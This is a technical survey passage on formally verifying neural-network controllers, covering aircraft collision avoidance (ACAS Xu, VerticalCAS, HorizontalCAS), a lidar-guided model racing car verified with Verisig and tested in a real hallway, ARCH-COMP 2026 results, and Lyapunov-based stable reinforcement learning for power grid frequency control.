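Three of the four intruders fly faster than the current ACAS Xu standards allow for. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum ground speed in those standards as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The fourth intruder flies at only 231 knots, so a speed limit does not remove every counterexample. All four counterexamples come from networks that compress an early prototype, so they do not show that the current ACAS Xu has the same faults.

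Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds near collisions under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 150 million simulated encounters produced about 1,700 near collisions, or one in 88,000. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these near collisions, whereas the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 150 million encounters produced only about seven near collisions, because the aircraft also had to reach the same altitude at the right moment.

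Since many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. The third encounter in the table shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to much lower ownship speeds. The guarantee also has little practical use, since nearly all of this speed range is above 600 knots.

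### Proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had obtained positive results for two smaller systems. ACAS X was not fully public, so they built open-source imitations of early versions. VerticalCAS gives climb and descend advisories, and HorizontalCAS gives the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu.

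For their proofs, they divided the state space into small cells and used a neural-network verifier to find every advisory that the networks might give in each cell. They then worked forwards in time, computing second by second which cells the aircraft could reach, assuming that any advisory found for a cell could be given at any point in it. This over-approximates the real behaviour, so the computed set may include near collisions that could not actually happen.

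In the VerticalCAS analysis, the intruder flies level and the pilot responds to an advisory to climb or descend by accelerating at 12.2 feet per second squared, or slightly more if the advisory is to strengthen a climb or descent. Under these assumptions, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds after that moment. Since each set depends only on the one before it, nothing new can become reachable later, so the proof holds for all time. Analysing the networks took 5.5 hours of processor time.

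Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened the assumptions to see when the proof would fail. It still held when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the assumed value by 5 feet per second squared, though the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. The proof failed when the difference could be 6 feet per second squared.

A three-second delay in the pilot's response also made near collisions reachable. If the pilot was still following an old advisory to climb when the system said to descend, the ownship could pass above the intruder, and the system would change its advice again. Adding a rule that blocked a second reversal restored the proof.

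HorizontalCAS was harder to verify. Its proof took 227 hours of processor time and assumes a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. When the intruder flew straight and turn rates were exact, the aircraft stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly.

Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts in the underlying decision model and retrained the networks. The new networks were safe even if each aircraft's turn rate varied by 0.2 degrees per second, but they gave more alerts, which pilots do not want. The method did not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be off by 5 percent of the distance to the intruder.

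### Proving the safe actions first

The network is the hardest part of a closed-loop proof to analyse, so one approach leaves it until last. Engineers first prove that, in each state, any action from a certain set, called the safe envelope, is safe. They then check that the network always chooses an action from that set.

The first proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control physical motion. Its central formula, [α]φ, means that φ is true in every state that the program α can reach. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a car approaching a stop sign. Suppose that the car is d metres from the stop line and travelling at v metres per second, that its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared, and that it can only coast or brake. In simplified notation, the claim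 is

v² ≤ 16d → [((brake ∪ (?(d ≥ v²/16 + v); coast)); move for up to 1 second)*] d ≥ 0.

The symbol ∪ means that the controller may choose either option. The question mark is a test, so the car may coast only if the condition in brackets is true. The star repeats the whole cycle any number of times. The whole formula means that a car that starts with enough room to stop will never cross the line, however often the controller chooses and whichever permitted action it takes.

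The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted action. The invariant here is v² ≤ 16d, which means the car still has room to stop.

- While the car brakes, v² and 16d both fall by 16 for every metre travelled, so the inequality stays true.
- While it coasts for up to a second, it covers at most v metres. The test required d ≥ v²/16 + v beforehand, so d is still at least v²/16 afterwards.
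- The invariant implies d ≥ 0, so the car has not crossed the line.

At 20 metres per second, the car may coast if it has at least 45 metres left and must brake otherwise.

It remains to check that, in every state with v² ≤ 16d, the network brakes unless d ≥ v²/16 + v. This is a property of single decisions, like those people wrote for ACAS Xu, but it comes from a proof about the car's motion. Checking it for each step therefore guarantees safety for a trip of any length.

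Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, made this method work for neural networks with hundreds of neurons. The main obstacle was that the conditions to be checked contain terms such as v², while standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Their tool encloses each curve between straight segments and passes the resulting linear problem to a standard verifier. In any region where the verifier reports a violation, the network is a linear function, so the tool can remove false alarms by checking the original, curved condition there exactly.

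Teuber and colleagues tested the method on policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy controlled a car following another at constant speed, and about 3 percent of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which ended in crashes. They retrained it, starting more of the training runs in the unsafe regions. They then proved it safe for unlimited time, except at very small distances, where an emergency brake would have to take over. Another policy steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It didn't crash in 30,000 time steps of testing, but they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The failures required sequences of gusts that almost never occurred in testing.

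Teuber and colleagues checked VerticalCAS networks against an envelope that earlier researchers had proved safe for vertical advisories. They examined eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", with the intruder in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each check took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and the tool mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions for each. In one case, the network reverses an earlier climb advisory to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

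Verifying these two networks does not prove that the whole system is safe, because as soon as one of them issues a different advisory, another network takes over, and that one may have failed verification. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict" advisories. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the two networks that had passed also produced counterexamples.

### Why the verdicts differ

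The results for turn advisories differ mainly because of speed. Bak and Tran also ran their method on the ACAS Xu networks with the two speeds from the HorizontalCAS proof, 200 and 185 feet per second, and all 38,400 pieces passed in about a minute. So with rounded inputs, the same networks that turned a slow aircraft into the path of a fast one are safe when the ownship is slightly faster than the intruder. The HorizontalCAS proof covers only that pair of speeds, so it could not have revealed the failures at others.

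Both analyses of VerticalCAS assume a level intruder and give guarantees without a time limit, but they start from different states. Julian and Kochenderfer began 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, or with the intruder at the edge of the altitude range, and then followed the networks' advisories. Teuber and colleagues covered every state in which the envelope guarantees that a safe course of action exists, combined with every previous advisory they examined. A network can give bad advice in some of these states and still be safe in practice if its earlier advisories never lead to those states.

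The networks also differed, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons in the 2019 proof and six layers of 45 in those that Teuber and colleagues checked.

The envelope method gives the stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on how the aircraft got into a state. This matters if a pilot ignores an advisory or an intruder appears late. But the method can reject a network that would never cause a near collision from a normal start.

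All these proofs assume that the system can locate the relevant objects, at least to within some error, that the designer knows what every vehicle might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough. Fulton and colleagues consider these assumptions typical of the field.

### Matching the table instead

None of these closed-loop proofs has led to the use of a neural network in a certified collision avoidance system. The approved versions of ACAS X still choose advisories from a lookup table, and Katz, Moss and colleagues expect certifying networks to require new regulatory processes. Researchers working on verification tools also still mostly verify single advisories, as in the ACAS Xu benchmark that Ladner and colleagues used.

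Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose certifying the system by requiring it to give the same advisory as the table at every point of the table's grid, which avoids the question of whether the aircraft collide. They run the network on every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. In flight, the combined system, which they call a Safety Net, rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one, or the network if there is not.

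| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both would fit into the memory of current aircraft computers. Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive check satisfies several of the European aviation regulator's draft objectives for machine learning, including verification against requirements. However, a production version would be much larger, because the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

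The guarantee is that the system matches the table, so the system is only as safe as the table. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier work using differential dynamic logic found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. A perfect copy of it would have had the same faults. Rounding values that fall between grid points can also change the advisory, because the original system interpolates between table entries.

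Showing that a collision avoidance system prevents collisions still requires a closed-loop proof, but rounding the inputs to its neural network could make that proof easier. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so their method works for networks of any size or type.

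## A model racing car: a proof in simulation and crashes in a hallway

The aircraft proofs assume that the system already has at least a rough position for the other aircraft. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning act directly on sensor readings, so a proof about them also needs a model of the sensor. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) attempted such a proof in *Case Study* for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. They trained policies in simulation, tried to prove them safe, and then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the simulated one.

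The car's only sensor in this study is a lidar, which sends out laser rays and measures how far each travels before it hits something. A full scan has 1,081 rays. Ten times a second, the policy reads some of them and outputs a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees.

### From a race to a formula

In the competition that the car was built for, teams want it to get round the track as fast as possible. The proof covers only the part about not crashing. The car can reach 40 miles per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues held the throttle constant at a setting that gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second (5 miles per hour). Constant throttle also means that the policy can't satisfy the formula by parking. The specification is

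□[0,7] (distance to each wall ≥ 0.3 m),

where [0,7] limits "always" to the first seven seconds. It has to hold from every starting point in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is enough for the car to take one right-angled turn and get roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The model treats the car as a single point, so the 0.3 metres also has to leave room for its body.

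The environment model has two parts. The first is a bicycle model, a standard description of a car with front steering. With the measured values for this car filled in, it is

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, v̇ = 1.633 (2.4 − v), θ̇ = (v / 0.45) tan δ.

A dot means "rate of change", x and y give the position in metres, v is the speed, θ is the heading, δ is the steering angle, and 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. At top speed and full steering, the car turns by about 82 degrees per second, so turning the corner takes at least 11 decisions. The model leaves out sideways slip, partly because most verification tools can't handle the function that describes it. Ivanov and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy at these low speeds.

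The second part predicts the lidar readings. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves the car at an angle φ from the perpendicular to that wall, the reading is d / cos φ, up to a maximum of 5 metres. Readings from rays nearly parallel to a wall are therefore very sensitive to the car's heading. With a wall 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81 degrees. For a ray that hits the wall head-on, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about a tenth of a millimetre.

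### Following every possible car at once

The method is forward reachability, which Julian and Kochenderfer also used for aircraft. For each decision, the verifier computes the set of states the car can be in and checks that none of them puts the car in the forbidden strip along any wall. This is difficult because each step involves the lidar model, the network and the equations of motion, which are very different kinds of mathematics.

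Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, solved part of this problem by turning the network into equations of motion as well. The racing policies use neurons that apply the function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, to a weighted sum z. Let g(t) = tanh(tz). Then g starts at 0, changes at the rate

ġ = z(1 − g²),

and reaches tanh(z), the neuron's output, at t = 1. Letting this equation run for one unit of imaginary time therefore gives the same result as evaluating the neuron. A whole layer runs at once, and then the next layer starts from its results.

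The network is now a hybrid system, one that alternates between continuous change and sudden switches. The car is one too, because its steering angle jumps ten times a second and the car moves smoothly in between. Verisig joins the two and passes them to Flow*, an existing tool for computing the reachable sets of hybrid systems.

The lidar model adds switches of its own. Near the corner, a ray could hit any of four walls, and each wall has its own formula. If a ray hits the front wall from some positions in the computed set and the side wall from others, the verifier has to follow both cases separately. Every additional ray can cause another split, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

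### How the error grows

Flow* can't compute the reachable sets exactly, so it encloses them in Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, wide enough to cover the difference between the polynomial and the function. The polynomial represents how quantities depend on each other, as linear bounds do for a single decision, but the remainder doesn't.

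A simplified car shows why this matters. Suppose the car starts up to 10 centimetres from the centre line, and each decision applies a correction of −0.5e to an offset of e, leaving an offset of 0.5e. In the Taylor model, the starting offset is 10z, with z between −1 and 1. Suppose also that enclosing the network adds an error of up to 0.2 centimetres per decision.

| Offset in cm | At the start | After one decision | After two decisions |
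|---|---|---|---|
| True range | ±10 | ±5 | ±2.5 |
| Plain intervals | ±10 | ±15 | ±22.5 |
| Taylor model | 10z | 5z ± 0.2 | 2.5z ± 0.5 |

With plain intervals, the offset and the correction are unrelated, so the computed range includes a car that is 10 centimetres to the right and steers another 5 to the right. That range grows by half at each decision, while the true range shrinks by half. In the Taylor model, the terms in z cancel correctly, but the remainders always add up. At the second decision, the old remainder contributes 0.2 through the offset and 0.1 through the correction, and the network adds another 0.2, for a total of 0.5.

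The hallway is 1.5 metres wide, so a car that keeps 0.3 metres from both walls can be at most 0.45 metres off centre. Bounds computed with plain intervals exceed that limit after four decisions, and those computed with the Taylor model exceed it after 12, but the car makes 70 decisions in seven seconds. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes the same problem in tools that convert between different kinds of sets. Each control cycle loses some information about dependence, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless.

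The usual remedy, as for single decisions, is to split the starting set, because the network is closer to a straight line over a narrower range. If cutting the range into ten pieces reduced the error in the example from 0.2 to 0.002 centimetres, the Taylor model would last for 23 decisions instead of 11, but ten times as many proofs would be needed.

Splitting the starting range can also show where a policy fails. Ivanov and colleagues had earlier tested a policy on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They tried to prove that the policy always earns a reward of at least 90, and succeeded for 12 of the 13 pieces of the range. In the remaining piece they found a starting point from which the reward was only 88.

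*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, describes a later version of the tool that replaces a Taylor model whose remainder has grown too large with a slightly bigger one that has no remainder. In the example, 2.5z ± 0.5 would become 3z, and the next correction would act on all of it. The tool also rotates the sets inside the network so that boxes fit around them more tightly. On a racing policy with 21 rays and a starting range of 5 millimetres, this cut the time from 52,021 seconds to 3,654 on a single processor core.

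### What the 2019 proofs covered

Ivanov and colleagues trained their policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. A policy received 10 points for every step without a crash, minus a penalty for steering hard on the straight, and lost 100 points for a crash. They included the steering penalty because smooth policies are easier to verify. Verisig was the only tool in which they could express the lidar model.

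The researchers first divided the 20-centimetre starting range into 40 pieces of 5 millimetres. If the proof failed, they tried pieces of 2 millimetres and then 1 millimetre. Verisig proved seven of the 12 policies that read 21 rays safe. It ran out of time on four others, and the software crashed on one. Each piece took between 1 and 2.5 hours on average.

Ivanov and colleagues put the limit for verification at roughly 250 neurons and 40 rays, but no verified policy reached both. The largest networks with a proof had two layers of 128 neurons and read 21 rays. The only success with 41 rays was a network with two layers of 64 neurons, though after 24 hours Verisig had not finished two of the 100 pieces of the starting range, which leaves 4 millimetres without a proof. With 61 rays, Verisig could not verify either of the two networks they tried.

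Checking the network took only about 10 percent of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the models of the car and especially the lidar. Faster methods for checking networks, such as those tested on the ACAS Xu benchmark, would therefore have saved little time.

### Crashes in the real hallway

The real hallway contained reflective surfaces. When a lidar ray hits one at certain angles, it reflects away from the sensor, which then reports open space in that direction. The lidar model did not include these reflections.

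Ivanov and colleagues drove each of the 12 policies ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unchanged. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall within seven seconds. Their results are grouped below by the outcome of verification.

| Policies | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe with 5 mm pieces (5 policies) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
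| Proved safe only with 2 mm pieces (2 policies) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| No proof (5 policies) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

One policy with a complete proof crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The crashes came from lidar readings that the environment model doesn't allow, so this is a measured case of the model gap. Lidar faults also caused the crashes in the covered hallway, where some reflections remained.

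Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real surroundings resemble the model. The covered hallway does show that the model was fairly accurate without reflections. But policies without a proof did just as well there, so the verdict itself predicted nothing. (Those policies may also be safe in the model, since the tool failed to reach a verdict on them and found no violation.)

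The difficulty of verifying a policy seems to have been more informative. A policy that needs very small pieces reacts strongly to small changes in its input, and a missing ray is a large change. The evidence is thin, though. All five policies in the first row of the table were trained with TD3 and both in the second with DDPG, so the training algorithm could explain the difference just as well.

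To confirm the cause, Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the corner in simulation. A DDPG policy that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe in 24 percent of simulated runs, while two TD3 policies that had each completed nine real runs safely were safe in 75 and 83 percent. Neither algorithm produced a policy that could cope with the missing rays.

A model of a racing car can be wrong about more than reflections. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) sorts the differences between simulation and reality into physical ones (such as tyre grip), sensing ones, and computing delays. The 2019 model simplifies all three, since it also ignores slip and any delay between a scan and the steering command. Those omissions would matter more at higher speeds.

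### Adding reflections to the model

The obvious next step is to add the reflections to the environment model and prove safety again. The reflections are hard to derive from physics because they depend on the material and angle of every surface. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, learned them from 115 of the recorded runs instead.

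They trained a second neural network to predict, from the car's position and the ideal scan, which rays will fail. The model then sets those rays to the maximum reading of 5 metres. A third network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the ideal scan before the policy receives it. The closed loop now contains three networks, the car and the original lidar model.

For one of the TD3 policies with 21 rays, Waite and colleagues proved that the car gets round the corner without crashing if it starts anywhere in the same 20-centimetre range. They had to cut that range into 8,236 pieces, most of them 0.025 millimetres wide. Each piece took three hours to verify on average and split into about seven cases, because the verifier often couldn't determine whether a ray would fail. The proofs would take 2.8 years if run one after another.

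The new proof covers a fault that had caused real crashes, but it depends on how well the learned model predicts that fault. The version small enough to verify got every ray right in 87 percent of scans, and those were the scans it had trained on, as there was too little data to set some aside for testing. For most policies it reproduced the real crash rates fairly well. One exception was a DDPG policy that was safe in 40 percent of real runs and 88 percent of simulated ones. The proof also assumes that the car starts exactly parallel to the walls. Waite and colleagues left a test on the real car to future work, so nobody knows from this study whether the verified system would have crashed less. (They also describe all 12 of the earlier policies as verified, although the 2019 results list proofs for only seven.)

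A learned fault model is specific to one hallway, so the proof no longer applies if someone hangs a mirror on the wall. An alternative is to monitor safety while the car drives. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests such monitors on a simulated F1/10 car with three or five missing rays.

### A robot with a steady safety rate and more collisions

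More recent work on robot navigation also uses lidar but does not include a closed-loop proof. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal among eight cylindrical obstacles. The policy takes 20 lidar values and a few other numbers as input, and its hidden layers have only 26 neurons each because the verifier needs a compact network.

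For a given state, the verifier uses Taylor models to compute a range that contains every action the policy could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. He and colleagues then simulate nine actions from that range for one control interval each and check that the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle. This takes about 2.5 seconds per state. Their safety rate is the share of visited states that pass. They point out that only the bounds on the actions are formally guaranteed, because the collision check tests only a sample of actions, each for a single decision.

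They compared the simulation with 500 trials on a physical robot.

| | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate in runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

He and colleagues take the steady safety rate as a sign that the policy keeps its margins in the real world. But collisions became almost five times as frequent while the rate held steady, because a few bad states in a long run hardly change an average. The overall rate is therefore a poor predictor of collisions on the physical robot. The researchers attribute the drop in success to factors such as sensor noise and motor delays. A check that simulates one interval at a time with ideal motion leaves out those delays.

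The measure was more useful for comparing policies in simulation. One policy had the lowest average cost, which counts steps spent too close to obstacles, but it had a lower safety rate than He and colleagues' policy and collided more often (4.0 percent against 1.7 percent).

### How large a system tools can verify in 2026

The ARCH competition has a category for closed loops with neural-network controllers. It complements VNN-COMP, a contest for networks on their own. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 problems. The problems were the same as in 2025, and with few exceptions the tools could solve the same ones. The tools improved mainly in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

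| Problem | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 50 in 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude | 50 in 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 in 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s; JuliaReach could not |
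| The same task, training on sets of inputs | 30 in 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 in 10 s | Only CORA succeeded, with each starting range cut to 40 percent |

(The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals, so its results are for a slightly different system.)

The pole on a cart is hard to verify even though it has only four state variables, compared with the quadrotor's 12. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is because the controller acts 50 times a second, and each decision adds to the over-approximation. The two robot controllers are the same size, perform the same task, and were both trained with reinforcement learning. One was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, which made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. Changing the training may therefore help someone who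 wants a proof more than waiting for a better verifier.

All the networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Even so, a spacecraft docking problem remained unsolved for another year. More importantly for the racing car, every controller reads the system's state directly, so none of the 12 problems includes a model of a sensor like lidar, which was the hardest part of the 2019 proofs. Neither the 2023 study nor the 2026 robot used more than 41 rays, the number Verisig almost managed in 2019, and a full scan has 26 times as many.

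Ivanov and colleagues suggested in 2019 that verifiers could use the structure of the track to avoid analysing long runs of the car. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for a simulated F1/10 car with a learned perception system. It analyses one track segment at a time, for at most 30 steps each. With perfect perception, the controller finishes every segment facing straight ahead, as it must to start the next one safely, so the segments can follow each other in any order. The trade-off is a much cruder environment model, in which the car moves from one square of a grid to the next.

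## Grid frequency control: stability guaranteed by the shape of the controller

When a verifier follows a system decision by decision, both its work and the error it must contain grow at every step. For frequency control, power grid researchers avoid this by proving on paper that every controller of a certain shape keeps the grid stable, then letting reinforcement learning choose only among controllers of that shape.

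### What operators need after a disturbance

Alternating current has a nominal frequency of 50 or 60 hertz, depending on the grid. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes the three traditional layers of response. Primary control stops the change within about 20 seconds, secondary control restores the nominal frequency over the next few minutes, and tertiary control then divides generation among the generators to minimize cost.

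In the first seconds, operators need the frequency to settle. They also need it to stay close to nominal while it settles, because a deep dip can trigger protective equipment and even cause cascading failures.

Conventional generators have heavy rotating parts whose inertia slows any change in frequency. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that lack this inertia but can adjust their power almost freely. Inverters usually follow linear droop control, which changes their power in proportion to the frequency deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to look for a better rule. Each controller reads only the frequency at its own bus, a point in the grid where lines, generators and loads meet. The training objective adds the largest frequency deviation at each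 bus to a small multiple of the average squared control effort.

For comparison, they also trained an ordinary neural network on this objective alone. Its training loss levelled off, as if it had learned the task, but in a later simulation it made the grid unstable and caused very large oscillations. Each training run had covered only two seconds and had started close to normal operation.

### A quantity that always falls

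The idea behind the guarantee is easiest to see in a grid with a single bus. Let ω be the deviation from the nominal frequency. The swing equation, the standard model of how frequency responds to an imbalance, is then

M · dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω).

Here p is the surplus of power (negative for a shortfall), M is the inertia, and D measures how strongly generators and loads counteract a frequency deviation without the inverter. The controller sets u(ω), the amount by which the inverter cuts its output. At low frequency, u should be negative so that the inverter supplies more power.

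Suppose M is 10, so a shortfall of 10 megawatts makes the frequency fall by 1 hertz per second, and D is 10 megawatts per hertz. The grid suddenly loses 6 megawatts, so p = −6. Under the droop rule u = 20ω, the frequency can settle only where −6 − 10ω − 20ω = 0, so the equilibrium is ω* = −0.2 hertz.

To prove that the frequency gets there, one can use a Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a function of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory. It is a certificate: once someone has checked these properties, stability follows for all time, and nobody has to compute a trajectory. For one bus, a suitable function is

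V = ½M(ω − ω*)².

At the equilibrium, p = Dω* + u(ω*). Substituting this into the swing equation gives

dV/dt = M(ω − ω*) · dω/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)).

The first term is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. If u is increasing, ω − ω* and u(ω) − u(ω*) never have opposite signs, so the second term can't be positive. V therefore decreases for every increasing u, including nonlinear ones.

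In the example, V starts at 0.2 and is falling at 1.2 per second. By the time the frequency is 0.1 hertz below nominal, V is 0.05 and is falling at 0.3 per second. Even without the inverter, the first term shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by 63 percent every second.

| Controller | Increasing? | After losing 6 megawatts, the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Yes (flat) | settles 0.6 Hz below nominal |
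| Droop, u = 20ω | Yes | settles 0.2 Hz below nominal |
| Droop, but with at most 2 MW of extra power | Yes | settles 0.4 Hz below nominal |
| Droop down to −0.1 Hz, then 4 MW less help for each further 0.1 Hz | No | keeps falling |

The last controller works correctly for any shortfall below 3 megawatts, because the frequency never drops far enough to reach the faulty part of the rule. If all its training runs had used shortfalls this small, nobody would have noticed the fault.

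The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. Because of D, V would still fall in this example if u decreased by less than 10 megawatts per hertz. That leaves a margin for rounding errors.

### From one bus to a whole grid

Buses in a real grid exchange power. Each has a voltage angle θ, which measures how far its alternating current is ahead of or behind the others. The full swing equation for bus i is

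dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ,

Mᵢ · dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where the sum runs over all buses j connected to bus i, and Bᵢⱼ is the strength of the line between them. A line acts rather like a spring. The bus that is ahead sends power to the one behind, which slows the first and speeds up the second. This pull is strongest when the two are 90 degrees apart and weakens beyond that.

The Lyapunov function for the whole grid adds the energy stored in these springs to the sum of the one-bus functions. The power flows cancel in its rate of change because whatever leaves one bus arrives at another, so each bus contributes only the same pair of terms as before. The total energy momentarily stops falling when every bus is at ω*, even if the angles are still wrong, so Cui and colleagues add a small term that combines the errors in angle and frequency.

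Their theorem is that the equilibrium is exponentially stable if each controller's output increases with the frequency deviation at its own bus. Exponentially stable means that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. They state this for every starting state in which connected buses are less than 90 degrees apart. It holds for any inertia, damping, line strengths and grid layout, as long as an equilibrium exists within that range of angles. By contrast, the HorizontalCAS proof for aircraft applied to only one pair of speeds.

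However, the stated range of starting states is too wide. The published proof shows that V falls while the angles are within 90 degrees, but not that the angles stay within that limit. Two generators that are 80 degrees apart and separating quickly can pass 90 degrees, and the proof then no longer applies. The standard remedy is to accept only starting states where V is lower than anywhere on the 90-degree boundary. Because V can't rise, the grid can't reach the boundary from such a state. The size of this smaller region depends on the grid's parameters.

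### Building the shape into the network

It remains to make sure that training can produce only increasing functions that are zero at zero deviation, so that the inverter does nothing when the frequency is right. Cui and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, stacked so that they switch on one after another as the deviation grows. With three neurons for positive deviations, the controller might be

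u(ω) = 20 ReLU(ω) − 15 ReLU(ω − 0.1) + 25 ReLU(ω − 0.2).

The function's slope is 20 up to 0.1 hertz, 20 − 15 = 5 from there to 0.2 hertz, and 5 + 25 = 30 after that. At 0.25 hertz the output is 4 megawatts. If training were allowed to change the −15 to −25, the middle slope would become −5 and the function would no longer be increasing.

The training algorithm therefore adjusts the slopes (20, 5 and 30) and the distances between the bends, and computes the weights from them. The slopes and distances must not be negative. Jiang and colleagues, for example, ensure this by computing each one as the square of an unrestricted number. A mirror image of this construction handles negative deviations, and a cap keeps the output within the inverter's limits without making it decrease anywhere.

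Cui and colleagues also prove that, with enough neurons, such a network can approximate any bounded, reasonably smooth increasing function through zero as closely as desired. Requiring the function to be increasing may still rule out a better controller, but using this network to represent it rules out almost nothing else.

No solver has to examine the finished network. A retrained controller still has the right shape, so it needs no new proof, unlike a retrained ACAS Xu network. The proof also holds for any number of neurons. This works because each controller has a single input and the theorem requires only one simple property of the controller. No comparable property of a steering policy would guarantee that a car never hits a wall.

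### Results in simulation

Cui and colleagues tested their controllers on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. Averaged over different starting conditions, the loss was about 11.4 percent lower than with linear droop control, even though they had optimised the droop slopes for the same objective. When a load suddenly increased, both methods allowed about the same maximum frequency deviation, but the learned controllers used much less control effort, which accounted for most of their advantage in that test.

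They also trained networks of the same shape with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not use the grid's equations. Their own method took about a quarter of the time and reached a 5.4 percent lower loss. The stability guarantee is the same for both, because it depends on the shape of the networks and not on how well they were trained.

These tests cover only a small part of the region in the theorem. The starting angles were within about 6 degrees of zero at each bus, and the starting frequencies within 0.15 hertz of the equilibrium.

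### Losses and delays

The proof assumes that lines have no resistance, that voltages stay fixed and that each generator has only two state variables, its angle and its speed. The simulations used a more realistic model with six variables per generator, along with turbine controls and the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency. The learned controllers remained stable in the simulations, which is useful evidence that stability can hold beyond the proof's assumptions, but the theorem does not cover the more detailed model.

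The difference could matter if the inverter responds with a delay, for example. The theorem puts no upper limit on how steep a controller may be, because it assumes that the inverter responds instantly. In the one-bus example, a droop slope of 200 megawatts per hertz satisfies the condition, but if the inverter responds a tenth of a second late, it overcorrects each time and the oscillations grow.

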